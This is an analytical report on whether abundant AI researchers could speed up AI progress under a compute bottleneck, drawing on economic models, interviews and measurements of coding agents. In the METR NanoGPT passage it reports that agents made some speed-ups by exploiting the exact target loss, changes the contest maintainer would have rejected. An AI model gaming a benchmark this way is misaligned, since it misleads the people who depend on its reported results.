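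A company with OpenAI's chips but staff who think ten times more slowly would presumably make much slower progress. It would then be a strange coincidence if researchers ten times faster than OpenAI's made hardly any difference, yet the CES function implies this when σ is low. With σ at 0.61 and labour's weight at one third, a tenth of the labour cuts effort to 31% of its present level, while ten times the labour raises it only to 160%.

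But it need not be a coincidence, because companies choose how many chips to buy. The slow company's staff couldn't write experiments fast enough to use most of its chips, so it would have bought fewer. For any laboratory that balances its spending, both labour and compute matter, however fast its staff work. Researchers at the real companies ask for more compute, which suggests that they aren't in the slow company's position.

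The history of compute is harder for a sceptic to explain. Computing power for AI research has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If σ were well below 1, chips should by now be plentiful relative to labour and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on them, but that share isn't shrinking. The sceptic can answer that experiments have had to grow with the models, so a company needs far more compute to run the same number. Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should have slowed, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips and the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago. Progress doesn't seem to have slowed. But the world total may be the wrong number to count, since a leading company could have kept up its own number of large experiments by spending more each year. Whether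 past discoveries needed those experiments is a separate historical question.

Davidson also objects to treating research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, because if there are several ways to improve AI, a laboratory needs only one that makes good use of plentiful labour and few chips. He still expects a shortage of compute to matter, mainly in the later stages, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Even under his own assumptions, however, the shortage would matter fairly early. With labour and compute weighted equally, 900 times the labour raises output about 10-fold if σ is 0.83, compared with 30-fold if σ is 1.

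### Getting more from the same chips

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson listed ways AI systems could use abundant thinking to save compute on experiments. Forethought asked five AI researchers about several of these methods, and their answers differed widely.

Extra labour could reduce the need for compute by choosing and designing experiments better. If a tenth of a laboratory's experiments produce most of its useful results, picking them out in advance would let it use far fewer chips. One researcher thought the value of experiments probably varies this much. Another thought that good researchers already choose well, that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do, and that past experiments give only limited guidance about new ones. Guesses for the speed-up from better design in the experimental part of a project ranged from about 10% to fivefold. Present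 AI systems seem to lack the research taste that the higher figures require, although an AGI-level system would have as much of it as a human researcher.

Better planning could also help across a whole company. Each team now plans its own experiments, but AI systems that had read every result could look for the few runs that would answer the most questions. The researchers disagreed even more about how much this would help. One thought that allocating people and chips better could make projects 10 to 100 times as fast, and another thought it would make little difference.

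An AI system can save compute by watching every experiment continuously and ending it once the result is clear. Suppose one idea in ten works, and the laboratory can recognise each failure a fifth of the way through. Ten trials then use as much compute as 2.8 full runs, so the same chips can test about 3.6 times as many ideas. Even if the laboratory recognised every failure instantly, it could test at most ten times as many, because the successful trials would still run to the end. The real gain would be smaller, since people already stop runs that are obviously failing. Stopping early also risks discarding good ideas, because a change that slows learning at first may still produce a better model.

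**Running smaller experiments** could save the most compute. An experiment a thousandth of the size uses a thousandth of the compute, and coding time is usually the bottleneck in small experiments, so AI labour would help directly. According to Davidson, OpenAI predicted a GPT model's performance from experiments using a ten-thousandth of the compute. One of the five researchers guessed that using small runs wherever possible would make the experimental work ten times as fast, while another guessed it would make the work 5% faster.

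It is easier to predict how a known method will perform at a larger scale than whether a new method will help. Sparse attention, for example, saves the most compute when texts are long. A small test on short texts might show no benefit, or miss a weakness that appears only on long ones.

The reliability of small experiments also affects how to interpret Whitfill and Wu's results. The frontier-experiments version of their model lets researchers learn from runs much smaller than the frontier, but it fixes the ratio between the two sizes. If AI systems kept finding ways to learn from still smaller runs, researchers could run more useful experiments on the same chips, and research effort could grow even if σ were zero. The case for large gains in that version depends entirely on whether AI systems can keep reducing the size of the experiments needed.

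**Running the same experiments more efficiently.** AI systems can rewrite code so that each experiment uses less chip time. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of the company's language models by 1%. Much larger gains may be possible, but they have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that if low-level code already runs at 50% efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

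**Improving models after training.** Some improvements need few experiments because they start from a finished model. Researchers can write better prompts, connect the model to tools, or build "scaffolding" (software that lets it work through a task in several steps). They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on selected examples). Davidson reported that fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and that a single improvement of this kind could raise performance in a particular area by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes by more than a twentyfold increase. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed said that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips does, so AI researchers could produce many more specialised models.

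These gains are real, but a twentyfold gain in one area doesn't mean a twentyfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Separate improvements may also overlap, and a better prompt can't supply an ability the model lacks. The figures date from 2023 and exclude methods that train a finished model further through long runs.

Another of the researchers suggested using most of the AI workers to produce training data. Large teams of AI systems would work together on hard problems, and the company would train the next model to imitate a whole team's output. This turns labour into better models without many experiments, but it takes a lot of inference compute, and the company benefits only after another training run.

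If methods like these, which need little compute, were enough, we might expect people outside the leading companies to have made more progress. A reader commenting on Davidson's talk points out that academic and open-source researchers greatly outnumber the companies' staff but seem to have made relatively little progress, presumably for lack of compute. This is some evidence for the objection. But lack of compute isn't the only possible explanation, because outsiders also can't see the companies' unpublished results, and the companies have hired many of the best researchers.

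**Waiting for long runs.** None of these methods makes a necessary run finish sooner. Suppose a project needs ten two-week experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. If people spend two weeks thinking between experiments, the project takes about 40 weeks. Researchers who thought instantly would still need 20 weeks, so they would only double the pace. A laboratory could shorten a run by giving it more chips, but if its stock is fixed, it must take them from other experiments.

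Davidson describes how a company could reduce the wait when training a new model from scratch by using a shorter training run. Suppose AI researchers have made training 10,000 times as efficient. A one-month run uses a third as much compute as a three-month run, so the company would get about 3,300 times the old effective compute instead of 10,000 times, but two months sooner. That is worthwhile when algorithms have improved enormously. If they had improved only fourfold, the one-month run would give just a third more effective compute than before, and the company would probably prefer to wait. So the method works best once progress is already very fast, and it can't explain how progress became fast.

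### What AI researchers expected

Forethought interviewed the five researchers in March 2024 and asked them to imagine the 900-fold increase in labour at their own company. They first considered one of their own projects that had taken at least a month, and then AI progress in general. The table shows their answers converted into speed-ups.

| Researcher | Own project | AI progress in general |
|---|---|---|
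| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | about 3 times for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for 10 years' worth |

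Forethought's summary range of 2 to 20 times leaves out the lowest answer, 1.5. All the answers are far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour, but each implies some speed-up, so none of the five researchers thought that a shortage of compute would cancel the benefit. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main obstacle.

The researchers disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected it to shrink as the company made more years' worth of progress, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. The interviews contain an argument for each view. One researcher thought progress would slow without more compute once the company had used up the easy improvements. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would bring it much sooner.

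Researcher 3 guessed at the gains from separate ways of saving compute: at least twofold from removing bugs, twofold from better design, tenfold from smaller runs and tenfold from better allocation. Multiplied together, these would make work at least 400 times as fast, but the same researcher's estimate for progress in general was 20 times. The gains presumably overlap, since a laboratory that avoids a pointless experiment doesn't also save compute by running it at a smaller size.

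This scenario is more favourable to AI labour than the one with fixed chips, because the company's compute keeps growing at its usual rate and the AI copies get their own additional chips, so they take nothing away from experiments. But the researchers were estimating AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from larger training runs that extra thinkers don't speed up. If better methods account for about half of progress, as Davidson guessed for the five years before his talk, algorithms would have to improve 3 times as fast for AI as a whole to progress twice as fast, and 39 times as fast for it to progress 20 times as fast. With labour's weight at one third and λ at 0.6, a σ a little below 1 fits the figure of 3. No value of σ gives 39, because even if labour could replace compute perfectly, 900 times the labour would make algorithms improve only about 31 times as fast. Reaching 39 would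 take less duplication or a larger weight for labour.

Five people can't settle which is closer to the truth, especially since Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade.

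## What past algorithmic progress depended on

AI algorithms improved quickly while companies were hiring more researchers, buying more chips and collecting better data, so it is hard to tell which of these the improvement depended on. If it came mostly from researchers' thinking, abundant AI labour should bring much more improvement. If it came from training ever larger models, progress would slow once the stock of chips stopped growing, however much AI labour a company had. If it came from better data, the effect of AI labour would depend largely on whether AI systems could produce such data.

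### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much capabilities have risen, subtract the rise that larger training runs would have produced with unchanged methods, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. The gains attributed to algorithms therefore include those from better data, as well as any error in estimating what compute contributed.

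*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them show the effect of compute alone. Suppose ten times the training compute triples the time horizon within a family. If the industry's training compute grew tenfold in two years while the time horizon grew ninefold, compute would account for one tripling and algorithms for the other. Algorithmic progress would then have had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute over two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. The paper's estimate from real data is about 3.5-fold a year.

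The best-known estimate is slightly lower. Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that efficiency rose about threefold a year. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year.

| Rate of progress | Time for efficiency to double | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 7.6 months | 240 times |
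| 3.5 times a year | 6.6 months | 530 times |
| 10 times a year | 3.6 months | 100,000 times |

The estimates differ partly because the figure of 3 covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's figure of 10 also includes post-training, such as training on human feedback or on problems with checkable answers. Companies publish very little about the compute they use for post-training, so that part of Ho's estimate is mostly judgement.

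Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the method used. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time, but few models with known training compute reach the same level. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise about 240 million-fold in a year.

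Statistical models use more of the data, but they need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. If companies with more chips also have better methods, the model can attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower, and Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The 3-times figure has a 95% range of 1.5 to 64, and Ho's own guess has an 80% range of 2 to 50.

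Ho also compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute. The small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions, which implies progress by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Progress of several-fold a year therefore seems well supported, but no exact rate does.

Even knowing the exact rate of past algorithmic progress wouldn't tell us what caused it. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute and not on labour at all. The model fits the record because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. It implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

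Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that labour doesn't matter, and the historical record can't test this assumption. In an appendix, they add human labour to the model and find that its predictions stay the same if labour and compute grow at similar rates. If AI labour became abundant while the stock of chips stayed fixed, labour would grow faster than compute, so this finding would not apply.

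### Old and new designs at different scales

Researchers can separate some of the causes of past progress by training old and new designs on the same data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions. These components included the methods for representing word order and for adjusting the model's weights during training. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including the move from an earlier design to transformers, improved it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlapped.

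Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, including better data. This brought the total efficiency gain to only about 76-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

The missing gains might appear only in larger models. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. For both designs, the loss L fell towards a floor of about 1.9 as training compute T grew:

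L − 1.9 = k × T^(−α),

where k is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14% of the remaining loss in an LSTM and 19% in a transformer. The difference looks small, but it compounds. To match a transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as T^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. Transformers with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the slope.

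Another gain that grows with scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into the model. Under their rule, ten times the compute would go to a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found in the Chinchilla paper that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The old rule wastes more compute as training runs get larger. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments.

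The table shows how Gundlach and colleagues divide the total gain of about 3,360-fold at the compute levels of 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |

For training runs of 10^16 arithmetic operations, tiny by current standards, the gain over the same period was only about 20-fold. That is a factor of about 1.3 a year, compared with 2.1 a year at the frontier.

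Much of the progress that looked like a steady flow of inventions may therefore have come from applying a few inventions to ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. How fast these models seem to progress depends on which older design they are compared with. If a company trains larger and larger models of this kind without changing the method, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at about twofold.

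The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that breakthroughs had come more often from simple methods that could use growing compute than from building human knowledge into AI systems, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The transformer dates from 2017, so on his account it was invented in the age of research, and much of its benefit came in the age of scaling.

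The numbers are very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips and had to extrapolate to training runs many thousands of times larger. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the extrapolation tied to a measured result. Researchers have also worked much harder to find good settings for large transformers than for large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured progress in all these variations.

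Scale can't easily explain the most recent progress. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely reason.

### Algorithms without the compute to use them

Gains that depend on scale would limit what AI labour could do with a fixed stock of chips. The usual model of capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Doubling A is then always as good as doubling T. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative,

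C = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. The units in the table are arbitrary.

| A | T | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the alternative model, raising A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until T grows as well, so a million AI researchers could make the algorithms ten times better without making the company's models any more capable. The usual measure of efficiency, C/T, can also mislead. It rises from 100 in the third row to 1,000 in the fourth, so someone using it would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms although A hasn't changed.

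Real algorithms are unlikely to be this extreme. A company with a fixed stock of chips would also keep the gains that its present scale already provides. It could even train somewhat larger models by taking chips from experiments, since final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. But it would lose the extra gain that came each year from a larger training run. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) raises the possibility that algorithmic progress would be half as fast with constant training compute.

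Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers had little reason to look for designs that would need far more chips than anybody had, and could not have tested them. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of training runs of the existing size. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

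This seems plausible, and it weakens forecasts based on the slow progress at small scales. The 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations came while the leading companies were mostly trying to improve much larger models. A determined effort by a very large number of AI researchers could presumably do better. But nobody has shown that enough improvements of this kind exist. Ho suspects they are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found more already.

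### What the inventions cost

A method that needs a lot of compute to be useful may have taken very little to invent. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. For each, he estimated the total computation in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

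The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 chip could do in about 11 hours at full speed. About half of the 36 innovations took no more computation than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

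These results suggest that a shortage of chips would not stop AI researchers from inventing new methods. But the compute behind each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations that took almost none, while computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If new methods need that much more compute each year, a fixed stock of chips would support fewer and fewer of them. Researchers may also have used more compute simply because they had it, and Barnett thinks this explains at least part of the increase.

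Even if the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need hardware equal to only about 1,000 H100s. OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025, enough for hundreds of such projects at once.

Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts, earlier work that an innovation built on, and most of the later tests that showed it still worked in larger models. The study also covers only methods that open developers used and published. And it counts every innovation equally, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a very small number of innovations produced most of the gains. The transformer is reassuring on this last point, since it was the most important change in their experiments and took among the least compute to invent.

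Small experiments led capable researchers to Kaplan's rule, which wasted more compute as models grew. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. AI systems doing research with few chips would face the same problem.

### Better data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that it is misleading to call all progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Ho offers some support for this by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that.

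Training data has changed a lot. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web text. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and pay specialists to produce examples. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

One very effective technique is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without helping a company train a model better than its current best.

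In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much data contributes to that progress. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text alone improved efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for newer recipes alone. With both changes together, efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or roughly 15-fold in six years, much less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate improvements.

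This conflicts less with the results on transformers than it seems to. The oldest recipe tested was GPT-2's, and GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Both experiments suggest that later refinements to the transformer did little for small models.

The 12-fold gain may not carry over to frontier models. Patel and Han point out that a small model can store only a limited amount of information, so careful selection of its training data helps it a lot. A large model can learn from much more text, even if some of it is poor. They also think many improvements to models mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

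If data was this important, AI labour could still produce a lot of progress, because much of the work behind better data is intellectual. Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that many past improvements were the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error, by choosing the text differently, training a model on it and seeing whether it does better. These experiments take compute, but the trial models can be small if the results carry over to larger models.

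Selecting better text from the web can't bring gains forever, since the supply is limited. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be a one-time boost. They see more room for AI labour in post-training, where developers build practice tasks that a program can score. AI systems could help design these tasks and keep making new ones for as long as models learned something useful from them.

Forethought identifies two ways that data could become harder to improve. First, much of today's high-quality data comes from human experts or from things people have built, such as complex software for a model to reproduce. Once AI systems surpass the best human work, they have to create better examples themselves, which takes a lot of thinking and compute. Second, AI researchers would invent methods that no human has written about. Today's models understand transformers partly because they have read millions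 of explanations and programs. For a new design, models would have only what AI systems had written, and they learn much less from a few examples than people do.

Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress, and that forecasts based on past trends may therefore overestimate its speed. But it argues that progress could still accelerate, because each problem would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so each still takes less time than the one before.

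The argument depends on the proportion staying the same. If good examples become harder to create as AI systems get further beyond human work, the later steps could take two or three times as long instead of 1.5 times as long, and the acceleration could disappear. Forethought expects a small effect mainly because data in many areas has already been approaching the level of the best human work. It considers it plausible, but doesn't demonstrate, that progress in those areas hasn't slowed. If it hasn't, going beyond that level may not be much harder.

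## What AI labour has done for AI research so far

AI companies now use AI labour in research on a large scale, so there is some evidence of its effects. The gains are very large on some individual tasks. Workers report smaller gains in their own output, and the overall pace of AI progress has changed even less.

### Speeding up a program

Anthropic gives its new Claude models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

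The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models improved, because they all had the same task. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a speed-up of real-world training. The human figure also covers no more than a day's work, so it doesn't show how much a person could speed up the code in a month.

METR tried a harder version of this test on a program that people had already spent two years optimising. The program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In a note on the contest, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents.

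*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) estimates what an improvement costs when people make it, in order to compare agents with people. Two leading contestants said that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 140 hours. METR combined this with an AI system's estimates of the work behind each record, and settled on 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost could be much higher, because the figure leaves out most of the background reading and discussion. One contestant estimated that he spent about 500 hours on these over the year.

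METR then gave six models the record from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. METR estimates that $10,000 of people's time would have produced a 4% improvement.

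METR calls the budget at which people and an agent make equal progress the agent's "expenditure horizon". The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, equivalent to 15 and 22 hours of human work. These numbers depend heavily on how much it costs people to make progress. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, it would rise to $14,400.

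The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the changes he would have rejected exploited the exact target loss, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. He liked one change, in which GPT-5.5 used its own logs to identify slow data loading and rewrote that part of the program. But he described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", and thought it would be less useful for other models.

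The study also gives some evidence about whether thinking or chips are scarcer. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, although METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Their experience supports the view that thinking is the scarcer input, but only for a model that trains in under two minutes, not for a laboratory that has to test its ideas on large models.

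### Why agents may run out of improvements

The same generation of systems can make one program 52 times as fast and another only 1.5% faster. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The robot does well on a full tree, but if people have already picked the tree over, few low apples are left and sending the robot out again brings in almost nothing.

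Let h be the share of possible improvements that the agent is able to find. If a laboratory spends x on people and y on agents, the share of improvements that nobody has found is

h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−px),

where p and q are the rates at which people and agents find improvements. The first term covers the improvements that either can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. The table uses illustrative numbers: agents work ten times as fast as people for the same money, but only 30% of the improvements are within their reach.

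| Money spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 19% | 10% |
| 5 units | 30% | 39% |
| 10 units | 30% | 63% |

With a budget of ten units, the laboratory does best by spending about 1.35 on agents and the rest on people. Together, the agents and people find 67% of the improvements. People alone would need about 11.2 units to find as many, so using agents that work ten times as fast as a person saves only about a tenth of the budget.

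In the usual models, AI either multiplies what researchers can do or replaces them, and a better AI system permanently raises the rate of progress. In the apple-picking model, the agent instead causes a single jump. People then resume work on what is left, at the same proportional rate as before, until a new AI system arrives that can make improvements the agent could not.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on code for training a small model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. Karpathy said the changes were real improvements that he had missed, but not novel research. In the NanoGPT contest, two of the changes credited to AI brought gains of about 1.2% and 0.9%. People devised the Muon optimiser, a new method of adjusting a model's weights, for the same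 contest. It brought a gain of 21%, and developers have since used it to train some very large models.

Small improvements can still be worth a lot of money. Without needing a deep new idea, Google's AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide by improving how the company schedules jobs.

The apple-picking model leaves out two things that could make agents more valuable. People and agents can work together, which METR's experiment didn't test either, and a person's discovery can create new easy improvements. Once somebody had invented Muon, for example, an agent could have tried hundreds of settings for it. Also, if an AI model with a longer reach came out every three months, the separate jumps would be hard to see and could look much like a lasting increase in pace. The apple-picking model is therefore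 a good reason not to extrapolate from an agent's first few days on a problem, but it doesn't rule out a large speed-up.

Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find fewer improvements in pretraining, where testing an idea at full scale is slow and expensive, than in prompts and scaffolding, where testing is cheap. They estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a heavily optimised program. METR's later figure for NanoGPT is only two or three days.

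### What workers report

Few workers spend their days optimising one program against a clock. The best way to measure how much AI helps with ordinary work is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without it. METR ran such a trial with AI tools from early 2025 and found that they slowed experienced open-source developers down. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because coding agents have improved so much since. METR now considers it very difficult to get an accurate estimate from this kind of trial, presumably in part because few developers still want to do half of their tasks without AI.

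Most of the recent figures therefore come from surveys. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report Anthropic published with the model, gives a higher figure of about 4 times. Anthropic also describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway.

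The fourfold figure is probably too high. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and because METR's research has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The respondents also work for the company that makes the model. They may also remember the hours AI saved them but forget the time they spent working out why a program failed.

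Staff were also much more cautious when asked about replacing people. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it could do so after three months' work on the software around it.

### Code and research inside the companies

Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024.

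By these figures, the code not credited to Claude could be as much as 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. People are unlikely to be typing more than they did before. Anthropic explains that its method misses some of Claude's code, and that the code not credited to Claude includes code generated by other programs. So Claude's true share is probably higher than 80%, and counting lines is a poor way to find out what people still do.

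Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, it still implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. The assumptions matter a great deal. If code has a one-third weight in a researcher's output, everything else stays fixed, and extra code can replace other work as easily as in the first of the two imaginary laboratories, eight times the code doubles output. If it replaces other work as poorly as in the second, output rises by only 41%.

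Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic wouldn't have paid someone to do that, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

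Measures of whole tasks are more informative than counts of lines of code. Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions at Anthropic in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The mix of tasks may have changed over the period.

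Anthropic has also tried to estimate how much of its research Claude does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report its estimate that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's R&D work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborates on more than 90%. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects Claude's course and approves the result. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

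Even a rapid rise in this share needn't mean a large speed-up. If the 26% refers to working time, and the tasks that Claude led took people no time, the work as a whole would be about 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law. Time spent on supervision would lower that figure, while help with the tasks that Claude doesn't lead would raise it.

In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal, though only by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026).

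The company's more detailed figures suggest that people still direct much of the work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, monitored training runs and fixed research infrastructure, and did little high-level planning.

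The intervention figure doesn't show how much labour the agents saved. A researcher who spends two minutes correcting an agent on an eight-hour task has saved nearly the whole day, whereas one who has to read through all of its work may have saved very little. OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and rose along with use of Codex, its coding agent. But researchers also had much more compute, so it is hard to tell how many of the additional experiments were due to the agents.

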